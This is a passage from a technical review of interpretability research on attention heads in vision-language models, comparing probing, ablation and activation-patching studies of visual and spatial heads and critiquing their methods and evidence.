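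Adding up the attention maps of the top three heads was enough to draw a box around the object. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 heads in its decoder, this worked for 86.5% of the descriptions in a standard test set. Shikra-7B, a model trained to output boxes, scored 87.0%. Averaged over ten models, the score for outlining objects rose from 64.5 with one head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 58.9 with five.

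Kang and colleagues' result is impressive, but three is the number of heads that works best for an outside observer trying to locate the object. The model can use information from all its heads, so this result does not establish that it relies on those three.

Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, did remove heads. They studied nine versions of LLaVA using counting questions whose answer is a single digit. A head's score combines the attention $\alpha$ that goes from the answer to the image with a measure $C$ of how concentrated that attention is:

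$$\text{score} = \alpha\,(1 + C\cdot f(l))$$

The factor $f(l)$ is largest in the first layers, so the score favours early heads by design. Bi and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring "visual heads" in the first third of the layers, and then other heads from the same layers. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on MMBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture:

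| Early heads removed | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| Top 10 | 69.3% | 75.2% |
| Top 20 | 49.7% | 55.8% |
| Top 30 | 15.3% | 29.7% |
| Top 50 | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| 20 others | 75.3% | 83.4% |
| 50 others | 71.8% | 82.7% |
| 80 others | 36.4% | 30.1% |
| 100 others | 13.7% | 11.5% |

The visual heads matter more than the others, since removing 30 of them hurts performance on POPE as much as removing 80 others. But removing the others still does damage, so the heads don't divide sharply into necessary and dispensable ones.

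The POPE scores also suggest that the ablation damages more than vision. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that had lost only its vision should still get about half of them right. A score of 15.6% probably means the ablated model has largely stopped giving usable answers.

*SparseMM* (2025) puts the share of visual heads at "approximately less than 5%". During generation, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. To save memory, *SparseMM* gives a larger share of this storage to heads with high visual scores. Generation became 1.38 times as fast and used 52% less memory, with similar performance. These savings require a useful ranking of heads, but not a natural boundary at 5% between visual heads and the rest.

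*Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the most demanding definition. A head scores highly as a CoRe ("context-aware retrieval") head only if the question's tokens attend to the part of the image that is relevant to the answer, which human annotators marked. For the question about the dog and the horse, attention to the sky would count towards a visual head's score but not a CoRe head's.

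In Qwen3-VL-4B, the CoRe scores were fairly stable across photographs, videos and two sets of documents, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.92. Of the roughly 58 heads in the top 5% for each dataset, about 30 were the same in all four. Four random sets of that size, drawn from the model's 1,152 heads, would almost never share a single head.

Removing the top five heads lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MMLongBench, a test with long inputs, from about 45.3% to 27.0%. With 30 removed, it fell below 7%. The abstract describes this as ablating the top 5%, but 30 heads are only 2.6% of the model's heads. Removing the lowest-ranked heads had little effect, less than removing random ones. This is the best evidence among these studies that a small set of heads is necessary, though accuracy on this test depends on more than finding the right part of the input.

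Sun and colleagues also restricted all heads except the CoRe heads to nearby tokens while the model processed the prompt. With 50 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 1,152 heads unrestricted, its average score on a video benchmark fell only from 65.8 to 64.8. This shows that most heads don't need access to distant tokens, but not that 50 heads are sufficient, because the other 1,102 were still attending to nearby tokens.

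### The same pattern or the same heads?

Both the CogVision and CogVSR papers call the sparsity of functional heads "universal". CogVision covers InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma models, while CogVSR has Llama 3.2 in place of Gemma. In both papers, the heat maps of heads by layer look similar, with a few high scores and many low ones. This supports the claim that few heads score highly in each model, but does not show that the same heads do so across models.

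A head's number within a layer is arbitrary because the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. Swapping two heads in a layer, together with all their matrices, would change the heat map but not the model's answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has 36 layers of 16 heads, so its map also has a different shape from the 7B model's 28 × 28 map.

The CogVision paper nevertheless reports "relatively high" correlations between the maps of different models. This may be partly because InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both started from the Qwen2.5 language model with seven billion parameters, so heads in the same position may have the same origin. The layer average in every probe's input could also raise the correlations, because two maps would match if the same depths were informative, even if the individual heads were unrelated.

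Bi and colleagues found that the correlation between models' visual-head scores was above 0.8 for models built on the same language model and below 0.1 for models from different families. This is consistent with the underlying language model influencing the scores.

The pattern of sparsity also varies between models. Sun and colleagues found high CoRe scores in a few places in Qwen3-VL, more widely in LLaVA-OneVision, and across nearly the entire depth of InternVL3.5. They suggest that InternVL's larger vision encoder produces visual tokens that the whole decoder can use, but the models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. But Schaumlöffel and colleagues' patching experiment found only a few influential heads in InternVL3.5-8B, mostly in layers 16 to 22. The two studies used different tasks, but many heads may attend to the relevant part of an image while only a few of them affect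 the answer.

The CogVision paper reports fewer functional heads in smaller models, but those models have fewer heads in total (336 in InternVL3-2B, compared with 784 in InternVL3-8B), so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean a lower percentage. Smaller models also answer fewer subquestions correctly, which leaves less data to train the probes and may keep probe accuracy below 0.9.

The same problem affects the claim by Sun and colleagues that larger models tolerate more sparsity. With about 4 to 5% of heads left unrestricted, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.0 point and Qwen3-VL-32B lost 0.7 points, but that is 50 heads in the 8B model and 200 in the 32B model. With 50 unrestricted heads, the 32B model lost 1.8 points. The larger model may therefore need a smaller share of its heads, but it doesn't need fewer of them. The location of these heads changed more clearly with model size, from scattered across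 the middle layers of the 4B model to a compact block around layers 44 to 56 of the 32B model.

### How much the list depends on the score

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested how far the selected heads depend on details of the scoring method. All their scores measured attention to a target region in Qwen3-VL-8B, but they varied three choices. The question was either about a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or about an object ("Find the truck."). The images were strips of comics or of photographs. The attention came from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question or from the tokens of the answer. This gave 12 versions of the score, and they compared the top 100 heads of each:

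| What changed | Heads in common out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Only the sample of images | 96 to 99 |
| Comics or photographs | 84 (median) |
| Type of question | 55 (median) |
| Tokens whose attention counts | 49 (median) |

The lists are therefore very reproducible when the scoring rule stays the same. Changing which tokens count replaces about half the heads, though the two lists still share 49, far more than the nine or so expected by chance. Stable results across datasets, like those for CoRe heads, show that a score measures something consistent, but a slightly different score might select many other heads just as consistently.

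Kadir and Sonntag also compared the scoring rules behind two published sets, "gaze heads" and "visual retrieval heads", which both attend to the part of the image that a question is about. On Qwen3-VL-8B, only two heads ranked in the top 20 under both rules. On seven other models, the number of heads in the top 100 under both rules ranged from 25 to 86.

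## Whether spatial heads are scarcer than other heads

The counts so far show that functional heads are sparse: few of a model's heads score highly for any function. Ma and colleagues go further and argue that spatial heads are scarce, meaning that models have fewer of them than of other functional heads. Their argument has four premises:

1. Few heads score highly for spatial perception and relational reasoning.
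2. Fewer heads score highly for these two functions than for the others.
3. This shortage helps explain why VLMs make spatial errors.
4. Models have latent spatial heads that a suitable input can activate.

### Are there fewer of them?

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at most seven heads pass the CogVSR threshold for each of the two spatial functions, which is under 1% of the model's heads. The share is also under 1% for four other functions, so these percentages don't show that spatial heads are unusually scarce. Only high-level visual perception and decision-making have larger shares, and both have unusually many heads.

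Functions in the "under 1%" group could still have different numbers of heads, for example two for spatial tasks and seven for knowledge recall. Ma and colleagues write that spatial heads often score lower than those for information extraction, and they publish heat maps for six models and curves of the sorted scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, the maps and curves use the same importance score as the percentages, which is a poor basis for comparing functions.

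The scores come from a joint classifier made of linear layers and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. In such a network, the scores of all heads for one function add up to the classifier's average logit for that function, apart from a contribution from its bias terms. The heads therefore divide a limited total. If five heads shared a total of 0.02 equally, each would score 0.004 and pass the threshold of 0.001, but if 50 heads shared it, each would score only 0.0004 and the function would appear to have no heads.

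A low, flat curve for spatial perception could therefore mean either that the model has hardly any spatial heads or that it has many that carry overlapping information. Ablation could help distinguish the two. If many heads overlap, removing the top few should do little damage, because the others still carry the information.

The classifier also has to distinguish between functions, so it is likely to give little weight to a head that two functions share. For example, some steps need both spatial and high-level perception, so the same head might be active in both, and its activity would do little to separate the two labels.

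A lack of training examples does not explain the low spatial counts. Spatial perception is the most common label in CogVSR, and relational reasoning is third with 576 subquestions. Decision-making has fewer examples (498) than either, but at least about three times as many high-scoring heads. This is the best evidence for the scarcity claim. The comparison with the other four functions is harder to interpret because each has only 106 to 272 examples, and the classifier may have learned them less well.

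CogVision uses separate probes, so crediting one head does not reduce the credit given to another, but its labels can't isolate spatial heads. The two datasets also rank the other functions differently by number of heads, even in the same model. In *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, math reasoning is one of the two most common functions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and decision-making is among the rare ones. In CogVSR, these positions are reversed. The difference must come from the questions or the scoring, so the ranking is weak evidence that spatial heads are scarce in the model itself.

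### Spatial Head Activation

Ma and colleagues try to activate latent spatial heads by changing the image, without altering any heads directly. Their method, Spatial Head Activation, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the relevant objects, then marks each one in the image with a bounding box and a mask covering its area. This is meant to reduce the processing the VLM needs to recognise the objects, leaving more for locating them.

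The researchers scored the answers in two ways. A language model judged whether each answer was correct, and an automatic measure checked how closely its text or meaning matched the reference answer:

| Model and input | Spatial, judge | Spatial, match | Relational, judge | Relational, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, original image | 61.37% | 56.82% | 63.25% | 58.13% |
| with boxes | 65.84% | 58.94% | 64.95% | 62.39% |
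| with masks | 59.70% | 59.80% | 66.82% | 56.47% |
| with both | 71.82% | 68.64% | 70.12% | 67.04% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, original image | 86.21% | 82.07% | 88.03% | 83.92% |
| with boxes | 90.07% | 86.93% | 89.84% | 85.75% |
| with masks | 87.57% | 83.38% | 91.22% | 85.11% |
| with both | 92.90% | 87.77% | 92.41% | 89.27% |

Boxes and masks together raised every score. InternVL3-2B's scores from the judge rose by 10.5 percentage points on spatial perception and 6.9 on relational reasoning. If the test set has the same mix of labels as the full dataset, this is about 23 more correct answers out of 216 and about 8 more out of 121. The effect of masks alone on InternVL3-2B is unclear, because for each function one measure rose and the other fell.

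InternVL3-2B's baseline spatial scores with the original image, 61.37% and 56.82%, are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for the same model after ablating random heads. Random ablation is unlikely to leave both scores unchanged to two decimal places, so one set is probably mislabelled. If the baseline scores came from the model with heads ablated, the table overstates the benefit of the boxes and masks.

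More seriously, the detector's prompt included the answer as well as the question, and told Gemini to mark all prominent objects mentioned in either. For example, one CogVSR subquestion is which blue thing is directly in front of the small blue bus, and the answer is the big blue car. If the detector received this pair, it would mark the bus and the car, and the VLM could answer correctly by naming the marked object that isn't the bus, without judging their positions. The paper does not specify whether the detector received the subquestions or only the main question. For the main question "Is the dog facing the horse?", the answer "true" names no objects, so including it would not reveal the answer to the VLM.

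Even without a leak, the marked picture is easier because the VLM no longer has to find the objects, and the edges of the boxes make their relative positions more obvious. A person might also answer faster and more accurately with such a picture, but that would not show that the boxes had activated dormant parts of the person's brain.

Ma and colleagues report that the number of spatial and relational heads rose in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Llama-3.2-90B. However, they give accuracy results for InternVL3-2B and Llama-3.2-90B, so only Llama-3.2-90B has both measurements. The head counts could also rise without any latent heads becoming active, in at least two ways. First, the scores use only correctly answered subquestions, so a more accurate model contributes more spatial examples. Second, if the researchers drew coloured outlines only on the pictures for spatial and relational steps, a head that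 responds to the outlines would help the classifier recognise those steps and so count as spatial.

A fairer test would use a detector that sees only the question, mark the images for all eight functions, and include a control with boxes around irrelevant objects. The researchers could then ablate the heads that passed the threshold only when the images were marked. If those heads produce the improvement, ablating them should eliminate most of it while leaving performance on the original images largely intact.

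In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interpreted the same kind of improvement differently. They highlighted important regions of an image using the VLM's own attention instead of an outside detector. They used about 100 annotated examples to find the decoder layers whose attention best matched the evidence for the answer. For each new question, they averaged those layers' attention, removed isolated spikes, smoothed the result and overlaid it on the image. This improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without retraining. They concluded that the models had already found the evidence but weren't making full use of it, an explanation that doesn't require latent heads.

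### Does a shortage of heads explain the errors?

Ma and colleagues do not test the third premise directly, but their results allow a rough check. If a shortage of heads causes errors, functions with few heads should have low accuracy. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, spatial perception does have the lowest accuracy of the following six functions:

| Function | Share of heads above threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
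| Spatial perception | under 1% | 80.0% |
| Relational reasoning | under 1% | 82.1% |
| Math reasoning | under 1% | 82.8% |
| Low-level visual perception | under 1% | 84.4% |
| Decision-making | about 3% | 86.5% |
| Knowledge recall | under 1% | 88.4% |

But knowledge recall has no more than seven heads and the highest accuracy, ahead of decision-making, which has about 24 heads. This shows that a function can work well with few high-scoring heads, but it does not refute the premise, because the questions differ in difficulty.

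The differences in accuracy are also small compared with the model's failure rate on whole questions, where it scored between 34% and 62% on the four source benchmarks. Accumulated errors may partly explain this failure rate. CogVSR questions have 3.3 steps on average, so if each step has an 83% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the model gets every step right only about 54% of the time, even if it is no worse at spatial steps than at others.

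### Attention in the wrong place

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, trace spatial errors to where the model's attention goes. They studied LLaVA-1.5 on What'sUp, a benchmark that includes photographs of two objects in controlled arrangements, such as a beer bottle on, under or beside an armchair. The visual tokens made up about 90% of the input but received about 10% of the attention.

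When Chen and colleagues doubled the attention weight on every visual token, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.7% on the photographs with one large and one small object, and from 73.1% to 70.9% on those with two small objects.

They then tested whether the location of the attention matters. An object detector drew boxes around the two objects, and the researchers measured how well the model's attention overlapped with the boxes. To see whether this overlap predicts correct answers, they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher overlap than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the first set of photographs, the AUROC rose from 0.52 in layer 1 to 0.95 in layer 17, and on the second, it was 0.85 in layer 17. It was much lower on everyday photographs, which the researchers attribute largely to mistakes by the object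 detector.

An AUROC of 0.95 is high, but it is only a correlation. LLaVA-1.5 was much better at "left" and "right" than at "on" and "under", and side-by-side objects produce different boxes from objects on top of each other. The overlap could therefore partly reflect which relation the picture shows. Calculating the AUROC separately for each relation would remove this problem.

AdaptVis, the intervention Chen and colleagues based on this diagnosis, is stronger evidence against scarcity. It sharpens or flattens every head's attention to the image, depending on how confident the model is. On the first set of photographs, it raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 48.2% to 98.2%. The model had the same heads before and after, so a lack of heads can't have limited its accuracy on this test.

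However, a model can look at the right objects and still answer incorrectly. When Chen and colleagues asked where the armchair was in relation to the bottle, instead of the reverse, accuracy in a two-option version of the task dropped from 76.4% to 35.2%. Both questions are about the same two objects in the same picture, so the model may have found them both times but confused which was which.

*Seeing but Not Believing* supports this distinction. In several model families, the deeper layers paid more attention to the relevant region than to the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong, so misdirected attention can't account for every error. This is consistent with the results for What'sUp, because attention can favour the relevant region whether the answer is right or wrong, but more strongly when it is right. The questions in *Seeing but Not Believing* were not specifically spatial,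 however.

### Position signals and large visual embeddings

In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that the decoder recognises what is in the image but loses track of where it is. The decoder encodes each token's position in the sequence as a rotation of its query and key vectors. Across 5,000 images, the visual token vectors entering LLaVA-1.5's decoder had lengths between about 10 and 1,000, compared with roughly 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. Qi and colleagues argue that such large vectors would dominate attention, so the model learns to attend to them less, which also weakens the position signal.

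Their mathematical argument concerns the attention weight $\alpha$ on a visual token. If $\ell$ is the token's score before the softmax and $\phi$ is the angle that encodes position, then

$$\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial \phi} = \alpha\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \phi} - \sum_k \alpha_k\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial \phi}\right)$$

The sum runs over all tokens. Because $\alpha$ multiplies the whole expression, a token with a small weight responds less to a change in position.

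This argument has two weaknesses. First, the formula describes only the absolute change in the weight. A shift in position that halves a weight of 0.1 could also halve a weight of 0.01, and the head could still tell the two positions apart. Second, the argument assumes that longer visual vectors produce longer queries and keys. But LLaVA-1.5's decoder, like most current ones, rescales every token's vector to a standard size before computing queries and keys, which largely cancels the difference in length. Length could still matter, because what a layer adds to a very long vector changes its direction less.

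When Qi and colleagues randomly shuffled the visual tokens before they entered the decoder, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on POPE, 0.33 on CV-Bench 2D, 0.85 on VQAv2 and 2.74 on GQA. This may mean that the decoder ignores token order, or that these benchmarks do not require it. When the researchers retrained the model with all 576 visual tokens averaged into one, accuracy fell by at most 8.5 points, so many of the questions apparently need little spatial detail. However, *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* reports that shuffling sharply lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a synthetic benchmark in which the objects' identities give no clue to the answer.

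To test the proposed cause, Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with visual tokens rescaled to the size of text tokens. They evaluated it on 3,000 questions about simple coloured shapes:

| Version | All questions | Absolute position | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6% | 76.3% | 36.9% |
| Rescaled | 59.3% | 79.6% | 39.0% |
| Rescaled, with features from earlier encoder layers | 64.8% | 83.4% | 46.2% |

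Rescaling alone added only 2.1 points on relative position, where the original model was weakest. Adding features from earlier layers of the vision encoder helped much more. The size of the visual tokens may therefore be part of the problem, but the information the encoder passes on seems to matter more.

Newer models also appear to get left and right mainly from the encoder. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, mirroring the decoder's position numbers changed at most 2.8% of the left-right answers that followed the image, while mirroring the encoder's position code changed most of them. The paper notes that this is consistent with large visual tokens suppressing the decoder's position signal, though it did not measure the tokens' size. It is equally consistent with the decoder not needing its own position signal because the encoder already supplies one.

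Spatial errors can also come from the vision encoder. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that VLMs attach information about an object's location to the word for that object. It traced failures in LLaVA and Llama models to incorrect location information, caused by a weak vision encoder or poor integration of image and text. More spatial heads in the decoder would not fix an error already in their input.

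SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned for spatial tasks. When *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* combined SpatialLadder's decoder with the original encoder, the hybrid kept the full improvement in accuracy. The reverse combination scored 4.1 points below the original model. So in this model, the original decoder could have made better use of the visual information it received. Fine-tuning could have improved the decoder by creating new spatial heads, redirecting existing ones or changing the MLPs.

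### How to separate the explanations

To test for misdirected attention, researchers could show a model pairs of pictures in which two objects swap places and select the questions it gets wrong. They could then force the heads to attend to the two objects while leaving the values the heads copy unchanged. If this corrects most of the errors, the heads were capable of the task but were attending to the wrong parts of the image. AdaptVis is a weaker version of this test because it sharpens or flattens the existing attention without specifying where it should go.

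The explanation based on large visual tokens instead predicts that the decoder should rely more on its own position signal after retraining with rescaled tokens. Shuffling the tokens or mirroring their position numbers should then change more answers than before. If accuracy improves but these tests don't change more answers, rescaling must have helped for another reason.

Testing for scarcity requires changing the number of spatial heads while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Researchers could freeze a model and train only ten heads on spatial questions, first using heads that patching had shown to affect spatial answers, then, in a separate copy, using heads from the same layers with no measurable effect. If the model is short of spatial heads, training new ones should help more than retraining the existing ones. If neither helps much, the problem is probably in the information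 the heads receive or in how later layers use their output.

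## Finding spatial heads by swapping activations

In activation patching, a head counts as spatial if copying its output from one run into another changes the model's answer about a spatial relation. Ma and colleagues instead call a head spatial if a classifier can detect from its output that the model is working on a spatial step.

Stöhr and colleagues applied this definition to Gemma3-4B, Ministral3-3B and InternVL3.5-4B. Earlier, *V-SEAM* (2025) combined patching with ablation to rank the ten most influential heads for several kinds of question, including spatial ones, in LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

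### Pictures that reverse the answer

The method needs pairs of pictures that differ in the relation between two objects and in as little else as possible. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, had already taken suitable photographs for their What'sUp benchmark. They used a tripod, kept the lighting nearly constant and moved only the objects, producing 205 sets of four pictures. In 408 of the 820 photographs, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table, chair or armchair. In the other 412, one household object is in front of, behind, left of or right of another on a black tabletop. Every arrangement appears equally often, so a model cannot improve its score by favouring arrangements that are common elsewhere, such as a mug on a table.

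Kamath and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best one chose the right caption out of four for 47.8% of the photographs, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for people tested on a sample. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, now describe the benchmark as largely saturated, but some small models still do poorly on parts of it. InternVL3.5-4B answered all of Stöhr and colleagues' left-right questions about the photographs correctly, but only 62.7% of the above-below questions.

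Stöhr and colleagues grouped the photographs into pairs with opposite relations. They also made two simpler sets, one with a red and a blue shape on a white background and one with rendered 3D objects.

In one pair, for example, a mug is to the left of a bowl in the "clean" picture and to the right of it in the "corrupted" picture. The question for both is whether the mug is to the left or right of the bowl. The researchers patched the activations of one head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run, at every token, and measured how far the model's preference moved from "right" towards "left". They resized all pictures to 448 × 448 pixels so that the visual tokens of the two runs would line up. Each picture served once as the clean one and once as the corrupted one, and the questions varied which object came first, so a head that always favours "left" gets no credit.

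They also kept only the pairs for which the model answered both questions correctly. If it answers "left" for both pictures, there is no difference in the answers for a head to transfer.

### The recovery score

The measure of preference is the logit difference, $LD$, which is the logit of the clean run's answer minus the logit of the corrupted run's answer. The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

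$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patch}} - LD_{\text{corr}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corr}}}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. In the clean run, "left" has a logit 3 higher than "right", so the model considers it about 20 times as likely ($e^3$). In the corrupted run, the difference is −2, which makes "right" about 7 times as likely. After patching one head, the difference is −0.5, so

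$$\text{recovery} = \frac{-0.5-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = \frac{1.5}{5} = 0.3$$

The model still answers "right", but less confidently. In this example the answer flips only when recovery exceeds 0.4. Stöhr and colleagues write that a head with a positive score restores the clean answer, which overstates the effect of a head with a small score. If the patch had lowered the difference to −2.5, recovery would have been −0.1, meaning the head's clean output pushed the model further towards the wrong answer.

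### A few heads in the middle of the decoder

In the vision encoder, almost no head had an effect by itself. The highest recovery was 0.025 in Ministral and InternVL and 0.05 in Gemma, excluding Gemma's noisy depth results. Patching the encoder's entire output recovered 0.98 to 1.0, but this is nearly guaranteed, because the image reaches the decoder only through the visual tokens, and replacing all of them turns the corrupted run into the clean one. Together, the results suggest that the encoder spreads information about position over many heads and tokens.

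Most decoder heads also scored close to zero, but a few scored much higher. Stöhr and colleagues calculated separate scores for the horizontal axis (left-right), the vertical axis (above-below) and depth (front-behind), and found five or six heads per model that contribute to all three:

| Model | Decoder heads | Range of recovery scores | Shared heads | Layers of shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
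| Gemma3-4B | 272 | −0.28 to 1.0 | 5 | 11 to 23 of 34 |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | −0.24 to 0.32 | 6 | 13 to 20 of 26 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | −0.08 to 0.26 | 6 | 15 to 27 of 36 |

In Ministral, the same six heads rank in the top ten for all three axes. The researchers call them "universal directional relation heads". Three random sets of ten heads would almost never share even one, so the overlap is not a coincidence.

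The evidence is weaker for Gemma, which answered only about half of the front-behind questions correctly. Its F1 score on these questions, which combines performance on the two possible answers, was about 34 to 35%, close to the 33% that a model would score by always giving the same answer. Hardly any pairs can therefore have met the requirement that both answers be correct, so Gemma's ranking for depth must be based on very little data. This may be why the five heads don't include its most influential one, head 0 in layer 17, which by itself recovered the whole difference on the other two axes.

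Calling these heads "directional" may also be an overstatement. The three question templates always put "left", "above" and "in front of" first, and "right", "below" and "behind" second. A head that signals "the first option is correct" would score well on all three axes without representing any direction. Stöhr and colleagues varied the order of the objects but not of the options, and they patched only directional questions. Reversing the options, or patching the same heads on a question such as "Is the mug red or blue?", would show how specific they are to space.

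### Removing an object instead of moving it

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, used patching to test whether a model has to locate two objects precisely before it can judge how they relate. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 614 What'sUp photographs. For each model, they selected up to 50 pairs, each with a source picture and a base picture. The base picture was the source picture after an image-editing model had erased the target object and filled in the background.

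They patched each head's output from the source run into the base run and calculated the mediation fraction:

$$MF = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{src}}}$$

$L$ is the model's loss on the correct answer, the average negative log probability it gives to the answer's tokens. As with the recovery score, a value of 1 means the head closes the whole gap and 0 means it has no effect. For locating the object, Liu and colleagues scored only the numbers in the bounding box's coordinates. For judging the relation, they scored the answer to a two-option question.

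The design comes from a study of object localization by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, who used 50 everyday photographs and calculated the mediation fraction from perplexity, $e^L$, instead of from the loss, $L$. For example, if a patch lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.1 and the source run's loss is 0.2, the fraction is 0.50 using loss and 0.71 using perplexity. The sizes of the scores are not comparable between the two studies, though both sets of scores can still be used to rank heads.

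Moving an object is also a better test for spatial heads than erasing it. If the mug is erased, a head that only signals the mug's presence could help restore the answer about where the mug is. If the mug is instead moved from left to right, that signal is the same in both runs, so swapping it doesn't change the answer. Some of Liu and colleagues' relation heads may therefore be recognising objects.

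Even so, the heads for judging relations were mostly different from those for drawing boxes. The table adds Schaumlöffel and colleagues' overlap between drawing a box and saying whether an object is present:

| Model | Box and presence, top 50 | Box and relation, top 50 | Box and relation, top 10 | Two random sets of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 | 7 | 2 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1.6 |
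| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | not tested | 3 | 2 | 3.2 |

The two LLaVA models use far more of the same heads for locating and recognising an object than for locating it and relating it to another object, although the studies used different photographs.

The top-ten lists share two or three heads, well above the about 0.1 expected by chance. But extending the lists to 50 heads adds no matches in LLaVA-1.5-13B and one in Qwen. Separate pathways could explain this, and so could rankings that are mostly noise below the first ten heads, which is plausible with at most 50 pairs. Ranking the heads separately on two halves of the pairs would show which explanation is right.

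Liu and colleagues then zero-ablated increasing numbers of heads. Relation accuracy fell fastest when they started with the heads that ranked highest for relations, so the ranking identifies heads that relation accuracy depends on. It also fell sharply when they removed the localization heads. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found a similar dependence between recognition and localization. A small overlap between two tasks' top-ranked heads therefore doesn't mean the tasks are independent, because one set of heads may use the other's output.

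The control heads in this ablation had scores near zero, and most lie outside the influential middle layers. Some of the difference in damage could therefore come from which layers were ablated rather than which heads. Random heads from the same layers as the spatial heads would be a better control.

Removing the heads with negative scores also lowered accuracy gradually. A head that pushes towards the wrong answer when researchers patch it alone can still be useful in an ordinary run, where its output matches the rest of the network.

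### Hiding an object from the decoder

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the visual tokens over the target object with an average visual token before they entered the decoder. The localization score is the share of predicted boxes that overlap sufficiently with the true box, averaged over three thresholds. The relation questions had four options. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

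| Tokens replaced | Share of image | Localization of target | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| Target object | 4.2% | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| Target and a margin of one token | 6.7% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| Same number as above, at random | 6.7% | 83.3% | 94.5% |

Hiding the target lowered localization by 64.93 points and relation accuracy by only 1.32. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs a rough layout of the scene to judge a relation, but not the objects' exact boundaries.

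However, the hidden object may have left clues to its position. A block of identical average tokens marks where it was. The other object also remained visible, and with only two objects in the photograph, a bowl on the right suggests a mug on the left. The random tokens don't control for either clue, because they are scattered and leave both objects mostly visible. A fairer test would hide both objects and add an equally large blank block somewhere else.

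When Liu and colleagues instead blocked later tokens from attending to the object tokens in every layer, LLaVA-1.5-13B's relation accuracy fell towards chance. Qwen's largest drops also came from this intervention. The decoder therefore does use information from the object tokens to judge relations, even if it needs less than it would to draw an accurate box.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B provide little evidence about relations. The model scored 24.82% before any intervention, about the 25% expected from guessing, so there was no ability for the intervention to remove. Its relation heads are also doubtful, because the patching experiment used an easier two-option question and kept only pairs that the model got right. A model that guesses would get half of such questions right too.

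Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that a model can draw a box around an object without using the arrangement of the object's tokens. When they copied an object's tokens into the surrounding area, the predicted box grew to match. Shuffling the tokens within the object left LLaVA-1.5-7B's localization score at 35.3%. They conclude that the arrangement of tokens within an object plays only a minor role, but this doesn't hold for InternVL3.5-8B, whose score fell from 72.6% to 37.7% after shuffling.

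### What patching adds to probing

A high recovery score shows two things that a probe does not, namely that the head's output affects the answer and that the difference it carries comes from the picture.

Liao and colleagues found a gap between what a probe could decode from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and what the model answered. Using the residual stream, the probe could tell whether the correct answer was "above" or "below" 94.1% of the time. The model answered 58.5% of these questions correctly, and 59.6% when the researchers replaced the picture with a grey rectangle. Amplifying the signal raised accuracy by 21 points with the picture and 19 without it, so even successful steering did not show that the model was using the picture.

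Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's success to a default preference for "above", but a constant preference could not distinguish the two kinds of question. The probe may have relied on the objects' names, since lamps are more often above tables than below them, or on visual information that the model does not use. Patching between swapped pictures would show no effect for a head that responds only to the names.

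Spatial information can also be present in a model's early layers before it affects the answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, added a vector for a different quadrant of the image to the residual stream at the object's word and checked whether the answer moved to that quadrant. In ten VLMs, the change had almost no effect before layer 8, although earlier work had found the spatial signal in early layers. The effect peaked between layers 8 and 16 in models with seven or eight billion parameters, and later in larger ones. This pattern fits the location of Stöhr and colleagues' shared heads.

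Probing can miss influential parts of a network as well as select irrelevant ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens over the objects could change the model's count, even though those tokens contained only weak traces of the total. A summary token already contained a fairly accurate count, but patching it had no effect until the final layers.

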